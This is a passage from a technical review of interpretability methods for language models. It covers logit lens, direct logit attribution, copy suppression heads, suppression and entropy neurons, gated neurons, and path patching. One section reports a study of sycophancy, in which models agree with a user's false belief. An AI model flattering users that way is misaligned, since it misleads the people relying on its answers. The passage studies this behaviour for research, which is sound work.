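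Datta and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about counting letters. They tested twelve Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 10,000 prompts in which 1, 2 and 3 were equally often the right answer. Most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" most of the time. Yet linear classifiers trained on the models' hidden states at the last token of the word could recover the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Some of the information may therefore never reach that position.

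To find where in the model a wrong count becomes more probable than the correct one, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the models had answered wrongly. They tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30 percentage points. The researchers attribute 9 points of suppression to that layer's attention, 8 to its MLP, and another 4 to the MLP one layer earlier, but they don't explain how these figures relate to the 30 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's effect was about 7 points, almost all of it from the MLP.

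A widening gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right counts is weak evidence of suppression. The lens usually gives both counts very little probability in early layers, so the gap starts near zero. On wrongly answered prompts it has to end above zero, so it will widen somewhere even if the right count was never ahead. Suppose a layer raises the wrong count from 2% to 40% and the right one from 1% to 25%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 15, which would count as suppression. But the log-probability margin of the right count over the wrong one improves from -0.69 to -0.47 nats, so by that measure the layer boosts the right answer.

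Looking only at failures also hides the times when late layers help, because a sample of wrong answers includes those that late layers spoiled but not those they corrected. In the multiple-choice study, Llama's accuracy on QASC rose from 0.59 after the Hard Decision Layer to 0.74 at the end, so the late layers corrected more answers than they spoiled.

Pandey looked for late reversals in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The prompts state a belief about a trivia question and ask, "Am I correct?" At each layer, Pandey used the lens to read the log-odds of the model's answer against the opposite answer. Pandey averaged the log-odds separately for prompts where the model agreed with a false belief and prompts where it correctly disagreed, then subtracted the first average from the second. Pandey tested each model on 200 pairs of prompts.

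In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 6.6 at layer 30 of 32 and fell to 3.5. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the last layer, at 1.9. Pandey takes the first two results as a sign that the model detects the error and then overrides it, and suggests that larger models spread the override over many layers. But the three models come from different families, so size is only one possible reason for the contrast.

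The measure also fits the override explanation poorly. If a model favoured the right answer midway on all prompts and then abandoned it on some, the two groups would look alike in the middle layers and separate later, so the difference between them would grow. In Gemma and Mistral it shrank. A curve for the sycophantic prompts alone would be better evidence if it showed the right answer ahead at an earlier layer. Pandey's main evidence for the override comes from interventions on attention heads rather than from these readings.

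Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measured the change in margin at each layer more directly. They asked five models whether an image contained a certain object. The absent objects were ones that often appear alongside things in the picture, which makes a model more likely to say yes. They first used activation patching to sort components into two pathways. The "grounding" components had larger effects when the model answered correctly, and the "hallucination" components had larger effects when it reported an object that wasn't there.

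A separate check used the logit lens on 200 questions per model. The table gives the average change per layer in the margin of the right answer over the wrong one.

| Model | Grounding layers, correct answers | Hallucination layers, correct answers | Grounding layers, hallucinated answers | Hallucination layers, hallucinated answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.62 | -0.68 | -0.79 | +0.46 |
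| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | +0.33 | +0.01 | -0.35 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | -0.14 | -0.29 | +0.23 | +0.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.93 | -1.00 | -0.43 | +0.10 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.31 | -0.06 | -0.22 | +0.05 |

Liu and colleagues report that four of the five models fit their prediction that both kinds of layer change sign between correct and hallucinated answers, though LLaVA fits only partly because its hallucination layers are almost neutral on correct answers. The exception is Llama-3.2-Vision, which takes in the image through separate cross-attention layers. The researchers think this makes its layer readings hard to interpret.

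The same layers can boost the right answer on one set of images and suppress it on another. Some of this reversal comes from sorting the questions by outcome. The layers' combined changes must lead to a positive margin for correct answers and a negative one for hallucinations, so layers that contribute a lot are likely to change sign between the two groups.

In Qwen3-VL and both InternVL3 models, the hallucination layers lower the right answer's margin when the model is correct and raise it when the model hallucinates. On average they work against the final answer in both cases, which is unexpected for layers that supposedly drive hallucinations. Rescaling would produce the same signs, because a growing residual stream shrinks the lens margin whichever answer is ahead. In Qwen3-VL, the three strongest hallucination components are all in the last tenth of the model, where a large margin may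 already have built up.

Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, however, because a change of scale alone would not have reversed any answers. When Liu and colleagues scaled down selected hallucination components, the rate of hallucinated objects fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy dropped by at most 2 points.

### Choosing an option and finding its letter

The multiple-choice profiles above come from the last position in the prompt, just before the answer letter. The model may already have judged the options by then. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, distinguish choosing the winning option from connecting it to the letter printed beside it, which they call binding. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions and on 100 prompts that only required the model to copy a colour.

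Linear classifiers were trained on the science questions to identify the winning option from the residual stream. At the line break after the last option, the classifiers succeeded from the middle layers on. At the answer prompt that follows the options, they did poorly until the late layers, where their accuracy rose sharply.

These classifiers could not distinguish an option's letter from its position, because the first option was always A. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, left the options in place, and tested the same classifiers without retraining them. The middle layers at the line break still indicated the right option's position but no longer its letter, while the late layers near the end of the prompt indicated only its new letter. The models seem to select an option first and then determine its letter.

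If so, the margin between two letters is a poor measure of the model's judgement until binding takes place. Suppose the middle layers select the second option while the model processes the line break, and attention in layer 25 then copies the letter "B" to the last position. DLA at that position would attribute a large boost for B over A to layer 25, though the layer only looked up the label for a choice made earlier.

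Binding would explain several features of the Hard Decision Layer. Before the jump, accuracy is near chance in every model except Mistral, even on easy questions. The jump comes at nearly the same depth for everyday and graduate-level questions, and its shape depends on the labels. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the QASC options with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.57 after layer 25 to 0.77 at the end. With letters, it rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. The questions and options were the same, so the larger late rise with Roman numerals probably reflects how the model handles less familiar labels. However, the two studies used different Qwen3 models, so confirming that the jump is binding would require running both experiments on one model.

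To measure judgement, a researcher can shuffle the letters, as Wong and colleagues did, and check whether a layer's reading follows the option or its label. The researcher can also leave out the letters and score the wording of each option, which removes the lookup but brings back the difficulties with multi-token answers.

### Readable but unused answers, and harmless drops

Wong and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses the winner from every position where it is readable. They took the part of the residual stream that their classifier used to identify the winner and copied it from one prompt into another. This had a large effect on the answer at the opening bracket just before the letter, but almost none at the line break after the last option, although the winner was easy to read there.

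Earlier positions still matter, as shown by patching a single direction at the line breaks after the options. This direction indicated whether an individual option was correct. Transferring it between options with the same letter restored 75% to 87% of the difference in the answer's logit in Llama, and 38% to 45% in Qwen. Matching the options by content instead restored almost nothing or made things worse. The useful signal therefore already depended on the letter, which complicates the idea that the model chooses an answer strictly before binding it to a letter.

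A falling reading is equally ambiguous. Wong and colleagues found that the winner became harder to read at the line break in later layers. They suggest that attention had already copied the information to the answer position, so it was no longer needed at the line break.

At the answer position, a shrinking margin may mean only that the model is becoming less confident. Suppose the right answer leads its rival by 4 nats at layer 30 and by 2 nats at the end. If these are the only two candidates, its probability falls from 98% to 88%. Language models learn from a loss that penalises overconfidence, so if the leading answer is right 88% of the time in such cases, the last layers have improved the prediction by reducing the margin. This recalibration reduces the leading answer's margin whether or not that answer is correct.

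Recalibration reduces a lead whichever answer holds it, and it doesn't put the other answer ahead. If late layers suppress correct answers in particular, a correct leader should lose more of its lead than an equally strong wrong one. Researchers could test this by grouping prompts by the answer that leads midway through the layers and comparing the late changes. Datta, Pandey, Liu and their colleagues grouped prompts by the final answer instead, which makes recalibration and suppression hard to tell apart.

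## Attention heads and neurons that promote or suppress answers

Researchers have identified what some attention heads and MLP neurons respond to and which tokens they promote or suppress. Several in the late layers suppress whichever answer has the highest score at that point, so a correct answer's score can drop near the end even in a model that works well.

### Name movers and negative name movers

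In the name task from Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small reads about Mary and John and must complete "John gave a drink to". Three attention heads near the end of the model, called name movers, attend from the last position to *Mary* and copy the name to the output. Each adds to the margin of *Mary* over *John*.

Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to *Mary*, but their outputs lower its logit. (L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero, in a model with 12 layers.) Wang and colleagues called such heads negative name movers. It is hard to see from this task alone why training would produce heads that systematically lower the right answer's logit.

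### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text. They describe its behaviour in three steps, which the prompt "All's fair in love and" illustrates:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict that a word from the text will come again, in this case "love".
2. At the word "and", the head picks up this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
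3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

The head increases the margin of "war" over "love". On the name task, the same steps lower the score for *Mary*, because *Mary* appears in the prompt and the name movers have already made it the leading prediction.

McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to calculate what it would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also used the weights to calculate where the head would attend if the model was predicting a particular token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it attended most strongly to an earlier copy of that token. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most in 78% of cases.

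The figure of 76.9% comes from an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. At each position, the researchers kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rated most likely to come next. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit, and they replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using the KL divergence. The effect explained is

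$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head averaged out}}}$$

where each $D$ is an average divergence over the web text. A value of 1 would mean that copy suppression reproduces the head's whole direct effect, and the result was 0.769. Where averaging out the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

This is strong evidence about what the head does when it acts, and most of the head's effect on the loss comes from its direct effect on the logits. The test provides less evidence about when the head acts, because it keeps the head's own attention weights for the tokens it retains. The researchers therefore don't have to predict how strongly the head will attend. They acknowledge that they can't say exactly when copy suppression switches on, or how strongly.

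### Why lowering the right answer can help

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it penalises overconfidence. Suppose earlier layers often predict that a word will repeat, giving it a probability of 90% and one alternative 10%. If the word repeats only 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.76. A head that lowers the repeated word's margin over the alternative by 1.35 nats brings its probability down to 70%, and the average loss falls to 0.61.

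The head makes the right answer less likely in the 70% of these cases where the word does repeat, raising the loss by 0.25, but it lowers the loss by 1.10 in the other 30%. The name task contains only prompts where copying *Mary* is right, so it shows only the head's harmful effect. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers GPT-2 small's loss on web text overall. They don't know why models develop such heads.

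A negative DLA term on a narrow set of prompts is therefore poor evidence that a component is harmful. The same head would look helpful on prompts where the repeated word is wrong.

### Copying comes before suppression in training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through the training of three models from Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. All three went through an early phase in which they preferred the repeated name, *John*. The 160-million-parameter model's preference for *Mary* was lowest at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it preferred her name on only 32% of prompts. Its loss on general text kept falling throughout this phase. Nine other training runs of models this size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, had the same dip in preference for *Mary*.

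To find the cause, the researchers selected heads that seemed to favour *John* and tested them on separate prompts. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over prompts without a repeated name. This raised *Mary*'s margin over *John* by 0.80 nats in the smallest model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In another test, they changed only the name these heads read at *John*'s first mention, and the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, so the heads were copying a particular name.

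In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin then picked the head whose replacement most reduced the margin of *Mary* over *John*. Each of these heads attended to the second mention of *John* and lowered the logit for *John*. They call it the suppressing head, but it boosts the margin because *John* is the wrong answer. They traced each of these heads back to the low point.

| Model | Attention to the second *John*, low point | Attention, end of training | Margin at the low point | Margin with the mature head transplanted |
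|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 160M | 0.009 | 0.934 | -0.75 | +0.85 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.062 | 0.336 | -0.70 | +1.88 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.014 | 0.527 | -0.54 | +0.98 |

At the low point, the suppressing heads barely attended to the repeated name and hardly lowered its logit. For the last column, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the final margin. The transplant is better evidence than the attention figures because it shows that this one head's learned weights are enough to reverse the early model's average preference.

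Choosing the heads by their importance at the end of training would miss a head that suppressed *John* early and later stopped. The finished models still preferred *Mary* on 78% to 99% of prompts after the chosen head was replaced, so they don't depend on that head alone.

It is unclear why copying develops first. Suppression may be useless until the model has learned to copy, because there would be no wrong prediction to suppress. The order might also come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin note that settling this would require changing the data or intervening during training. Two GPT-2 models showed a similar order, but the detailed account covers only the three Pythia models.

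### Heads that enforce a rule

The Sudoku model in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* has heads that lower digits that a row, column or box already contains and raise digits that it lacks. These heads mostly suppress moves that the rules forbid, unlike copy suppression, which lowers tokens that may well be right.

An ablation test on three heads replaced each head's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles. If a head suppresses illegal moves, ablating it should raise those moves' logits.

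| Head | Part of the grid | Change for illegal moves there | Change for illegal moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| L4H6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | -0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | -0.22 |
| L6H3 | Central box | +0.94 | -0.11 |

These are total effects on single logits, not DLA contributions, but their signs agree with the direct readings. Each head's effect is largely confined to its own part of the grid. The model has only eight layers and was trained only on Sudoku. A language model has no fixed list of illegal answers, so its heads may not specialize this clearly.

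### Promotion by MLPs

An influential early account described MLPs, also called feed-forward layers, mainly as promoters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined each neuron's fixed output vector. A neuron's score for a token is its DLA term for that token's logit, without the final normalisation. Annotators could often see a theme in the 30 tokens that a vector raised most. For example, one vector in GPT-2 raised "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

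Geva and colleagues then studied how a token reaches the top of the model's intermediate prediction, using two kinds of event. In a saturation event, an MLP moves the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays until the end. In an elimination event, an MLP moves the current top token out of first place. For each example, they took the MLP update that moved the top token furthest down the ranking. They recorded the promoted or displaced token's scores from the ten neurons with the largest outputs, and averaged the results over more than a thousand events of each kind.

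| Model and event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 (24 layers), saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | -4.9 |
| GPT-2 (24 layers), elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | -3.6 |
| WikiLM (16 layers), saturation | 1.2 | under 0.01 | -0.8 |
| WikiLM (16 layers), elimination | 0.5 | -0.01 | -0.5 |

The elimination rows are more informative, because a token that has just risen to first place was always likely to have high scores. The mean score of a displaced leader was close to zero rather than clearly negative. Geva and colleagues concluded that leaders usually lose their place because the MLP promotes another token past them. Oskin's later finding that losing tokens still receive a positive net contribution supports the same conclusion.

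The account fits the last layers less well. In the final two layers of GPT-2 and the final three of WikiLM, some of the largest neuron outputs strongly lowered the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced the most extreme scores to small groups of neurons, some of which promote rare tokens late in the model. These neurons were active mostly when the input was very short or the next token was easy to predict.

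### Prediction and suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, revised this account. They looked for neurons that promote or suppress a specific set of tokens, and they did so from the weights alone. For a neuron with output vector $v$, the effect on token $t$ is $x_t = w_t \cdot v$. Let $\bar{x}$ be the mean effect over the vocabulary and $s$ the standard deviation. Two statistics describe the shape of the distribution:

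$$\text{skew} = \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{x_t - \bar{x}}{s}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{x_t - \bar{x}}{s}\right)^4\right]$$

A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis means that a few tokens have effects far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether those effects are positive or negative. If a neuron lowers 1% of the vocabulary by one unit and leaves the rest unchanged, its effects have a kurtosis of about 98 and a skew of about -9.8. Raising the same tokens instead would give the same kurtosis and a skew of about +9.8.

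Gurnee and colleagues call neurons with high kurtosis prediction neurons if their skew is positive and suppression neurons if it is negative. One suppression neuron in a GPT-2 medium model lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. They also found partition neurons, which raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest, for example separating tokens that have a leading space from tokens that don't.

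In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons increased sharply at the very end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. In the Phi models, prediction neurons reached nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons reached 25%, several times the proportions in GPT-2 or Pythia.

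Suppression neurons also tend to activate when the tokens they suppress are about to appear. A neuron that suppresses years is far more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate. Similarly, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the next token would be "ing", and among those that used only one neuron, the ones based on suppression neurons did best.

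As in copy suppression, these components suppress answers that are likely to be right, which can make the prediction less overconfident. The evidence for neurons is weaker because their labels come from output weights, and a count of suppression neurons doesn't measure how often they activate or how much they contribute to a particular margin.

The Sudoku model has an extreme case of neurons that raise a whole group of tokens together. In its last MLP, 91 neurons each detect that a particular cell has only one possible digit left. When one of them activates, it raises the logits of all nine digits for that cell by almost the same amount. The correct digit already ranked first within its cell 98.8% of the time, and the neuron leaves its margin over the other eight digits almost unchanged, but it raises the correct move well above moves in other cells. Ablating the neurons for a cell lowered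 the correct move's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 59 percentage points.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons change the model's confidence without favouring any token. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one, L23.945, in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model. Its weights were among the largest in the model, but its effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron. That means it wrote a long vector nearly perpendicular to every difference between unembedding vectors.

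Such a neuron acts through the final normalisation. Its output makes the residual stream longer, which increases the divisor and brings all the logits closer together. Suppose the rest of the stream has a size of 4 and gives A a lead of 3 nats over B. An entropy neuron adds a vector of size 3 at right angles to both the stream and the answer direction. By Pythagoras, the divisor becomes

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$$

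and the margin shrinks to $3 \times 4/5 = 2.4$ nats. A was 20 times as likely as B and is now 11 times as likely.

The neuron's update is at right angles to the answer direction, so its direct logit attribution (DLA) is zero. The other components' DLA terms add up to the correct 2.4 nats because they all use the larger normalisation divisor, so these terms don't show which neuron reduced the margin. Finding it requires either ablating components and recalculating the normalisation, or directly measuring how much each component changes the divisor.

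An entropy neuron can contribute to the late loss of confidence seen in some layer profiles, but it can't explain why a wrong answer outranks the correct one, because a change of scale can't reverse the margin between them.

Gurnee and colleagues tested L23.945 by fixing its activation at a range of values. Higher values sharply increased the divisor and the entropy of the predictions, while the rank of the true next token barely changed. A neuron one layer earlier, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, had the reverse effect. The researchers caution that they chose these activation values themselves, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model uses the neurons to control its confidence. In some cases, raising the activation of L23.945 lowered the entropy instead.

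### Neurons that can add or subtract

GPT-2 and Pythia neurons can be strongly positive but never more than slightly negative, so a neuron whose output vector lowers a set of tokens nearly always suppresses them. Most current models use gated neurons, which don't work this way. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that the activation is a product of two readings of the normalised stream $x$:

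$$\text{activation} = \text{Swish}(g \cdot x) \times (r \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ is the neuron's gate weight vector and $r$ is its other input weight vector. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. When $g \cdot x$ is large and positive, the sign of $r \cdot x$ determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it.

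A gated neuron can boost an answer on one prompt and suppress it on another, depending on the sign of its activation. Suppose its output vector adds 0.1 nats to the margin of A over B per unit of activation. An activation of +8 then raises the margin by 0.8 nats, and an activation of -5 lowers it by 0.5. If we label the neuron as a prediction or suppression neuron from its output weights alone, we can get its usual effect backwards.

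One example is neuron 30.10972 in OLMo-7B. If other time-related words are among the likely next words but "when" is not yet, the neuron's activation is negative and it promotes "when". If neither "when" nor other time-related words are likely, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples because they were easy to interpret, so the examples may not be typical.

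They also compared input and output weights in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In the early and middle layers, the median neuron's output vector pointed in a similar direction to $r$, so an open neuron tends to strengthen what it detects. In the last layers, the median cosine between the output vector and $r$ was negative, so open neurons tend to weaken what they detect.

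This seems to conflict with the layer updates that Csordás and colleagues measured, which mostly strengthened the existing stream in the second half of the model. However, the median counts every neuron equally, even those that rarely activate, while a layer's update depends on which neurons are active and includes attention. Gerstner and Schütze hadn't yet used ablation to test whether the late neurons remove information that the model no longer needs.

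### Whether the two signs do separate jobs

A neuron has only one output vector, so its positive and negative activations always have opposite effects on any given margin. They can still serve different functions if they promote sets of tokens that rarely compete. Suppose adding a neuron's vector promotes colour words and subtracting it promotes legal terms. When the neuron promotes "red", it also suppresses "plaintiff", but this makes no difference in a sentence about paint.

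In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls each one a "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron's two poles can have unrelated jobs and still both count toward the 90%, so that figure doesn't measure how often the two jobs are related. Cammarata also warns that the estimate depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

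*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. It used the Jacobian lens to interpret the neurons' output vectors. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's activation has only one sign at any one position, so this result concerns single activations and doesn't compare what a neuron does when its activation is positive with what it does when its activation is negative.

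Their main example shows why the sign of a neuron's activation matters. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when the activation is negative, so in practice the neuron always subtracts its output vector, which promotes "John". Someone who looked only at its output weights would conclude that it suppresses "John".

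The "John" neuron works through activations of one sign, while the "when" neuron works through both signs for the same word. These cases don't show how often a neuron's positive and negative activations have separate functions. Using a neuron's actual activation on each prompt is therefore the safest way to measure its contribution to a margin.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Neuron-level splits are more useful if a few neurons account for most of a prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also describe neurons as sparse. In one mixture-of-experts model, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, and the loss rose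 by 2.9%.

That figure comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. To limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The test measures loss on ordinary text rather than the margin between two answers, which might depend on far fewer neurons. Still, the results suggest that a full neuron-by-neuron account of a prediction gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

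## Why a direct contribution can differ from a causal effect

A head can add 2 nats to the answer margin, yet removing it may change the margin by only 0.2 nats. Both figures can be correct because DLA splits the original run's margin among components, while ablation compares that run with a second one in which other components' outputs may also change.

The gap between the two has an exact form. Let $d_j$ be the DLA term of component $j$ in the ordinary run, and $d'_j$ its term after a researcher has replaced the output of component $i$. If each run uses its own normalisation divisor, the terms add up to that run's margin, $M$ or $M'$, apart from the bias constant. Subtracting one margin from the other gives

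$$M - M' = (d_i - d'_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_j - d'_j)$$

The left side is the total effect of component $i$. If the replacement is zero, $d'_i$ is zero and the first bracket is the component's DLA term. The sum contains everything DLA leaves out, namely changes in what other components write and in how the normalisation scales those outputs. This sum can make the total effect larger or smaller than the DLA term, or give it the opposite sign.

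### Indirect effects

Suppose layer 10 writes a vector that represents Italy, at right angles to the answer direction for *Rome* over *Paris*. Layer 20 reads this vector and raises the logit of *Rome* relative to *Paris* by 1.5 nats. DLA assigns 0 nats to layer 10 and all 1.5 to layer 20, but removing either layer lowers the relative logit by 1.5 nats.

DLA therefore misses layer 10 entirely. Total effects, by contrast, count the same chain twice. The two layers' total effects add up to 3 nats when there are only 1.5 to explain, so they can't replace DLA for dividing up a margin.

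*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from six subjects on which the model does well. For every head and MLP, they took the DLA term for the correct letter minus the average term for the letters A to D. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the sum of all positive terms.

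They then patched these 45 components one at a time, copying each component's output from one prompt into the run on another. They measured how much the first prompt's correct letter rose relative to the average of all four letters. This total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat".

One head, L24H18, has a large total effect that comes mostly through later heads. It attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct option and brings information about it to the last position. Later heads use this information to find the matching letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues call these "correct letter" heads, and one of them has the largest direct effect in the model. In the terms Wong and colleagues used for smaller models, much of the direct contribution comes from binding the chosen option to its letter.

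The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or that mixing outputs from two prompts had side effects.

Because this comparison started from components with high direct effects, it could not reveal components that act only indirectly. To find those, Lieberum and colleagues had to trace what feeds into the correct letter heads.

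DLA did better at identifying a group of components. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy on the donor prompts. This is good evidence that the group writes the answer to the output, but weaker evidence that it computes the answer, because the copied outputs already contain the results of earlier layers' processing of the donor prompt.

### Path patching

Path patching measures direct and indirect effects separately. Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for every later part of the model that uses it, whereas path patching changes it only for selected parts.

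Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used the technique on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. To measure the direct effect of the MLP in layer 10, the experimenter would:

1. Run GPT-2 small on the original prompt and save the MLP's output, $m$.
2. Run it on the same prompt with 1701 as the start year and save the new output, $m'$.
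3. Repeat the original run, but replace $m$ with $m'$ in the sum that enters the final normalisation. Layer 11 still reads $m$.

An MLP that normally favours years after 32 will now favour years after 01, which makes the model's answer worse. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter instead gives later components $m'$ and keeps $m$ in the final sum.

Hanna and colleagues scored the model by the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7% before any patching. The next table gives the fall in performance for three MLPs. Layer 11 is the last layer, so its MLP can only affect the output directly.

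| MLP | Fall when patching the direct path | Fall when patching paths through later MLPs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

The researchers also multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix, which gives its DLA terms without the normalisation. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raised the logits of years after the start year. The MLP in layer 8 showed no such pattern, which fits its small direct effect, so DLA alone would have made it look unimportant.

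The attention heads are a more extreme case because they raise the logit of the start year, 32 in the example, above that of every other token. Since 32 is a wrong answer, DLA for the margin of 33 over 32 would list these heads as suppressing the right answer. Their main role seems to be passing the MLPs the year that the answer must exceed. Hanna and colleagues tried other circuits of similar size that included none of these heads, and those circuits performed very poorly.

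For direct effects, the two methods agreed. Hanna and colleagues repeated their unembedding analysis with path patching and found the same patterns for heads, whole MLPs and single neurons, though the sizes differed. The algebra predicts this. Apart from a change in the divisor, patching the direct path changes a margin by

$$\frac{u \cdot (m - m')}{\sigma^*}$$

which is the difference between the MLP's DLA terms on the two prompts. The agreement shows that leaving out the normalisation did little harm in this model. It doesn't show that DLA captures a component's total effect, because path patching deliberately blocked the other routes.

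### Erasure

Suppose a head adds 2 nats to A's margin, and a later layer reads the head's output and subtracts 1.8. DLA assigns +2 to the head and -1.8 to the later layer. If we remove the head, the later layer has nothing to cancel, so both contributions disappear and the margin falls by only 0.2.

The list of terms would look the same if the later layer were responding to something else, such as evidence for B. In that case its -1.8 would remain after we removed the head, and the margin would fall by the full 2 nats. DLA can't distinguish these cases because it measures only what each component wrote, not what caused the component to write it.

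*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* tested for this dependence in GELU-4L, the four-layer model in which several layer-2 heads largely cancel an earlier head's output. To track the earlier head, L0H2, the researchers measured how much of its output $b$ was present in a vector $a$:

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{|b|^2}$$

A value of 1 means L0H2's output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. When $a$ was the residual stream, the value stayed near 1 until layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of that head's output.

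The researchers then subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that these six heads copy, while leaving it in the stream and keeping the heads' attention weights fixed. With this change, 0.91 of the output survived layer 2's attention. This is strong evidence that the heads were erasing what L0H2 had written, and didn't just happen to write in the opposite direction.

The researchers also built four prompts on which DLA is misleading. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model gives *bottom* a log-probability 1.07 nats higher than *top*. DLA attributes a sizeable contribution to *bottom* to head L0H2. When the researchers fed L0H2 unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed, whereas the same test strongly affected the four other heads with the highest DLA terms. L0H2 writes nearly the same vector for any prompt, and that vector happens to favour *bottom*.

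Both terms that DLA measures are real. L0H2 wrote towards *bottom*, and the later heads removed most of what it wrote. It is a mistake to read one term without the other, but a researcher needs an intervention to know which terms belong together. The paper recommends adding activation patching and using prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference averages out.

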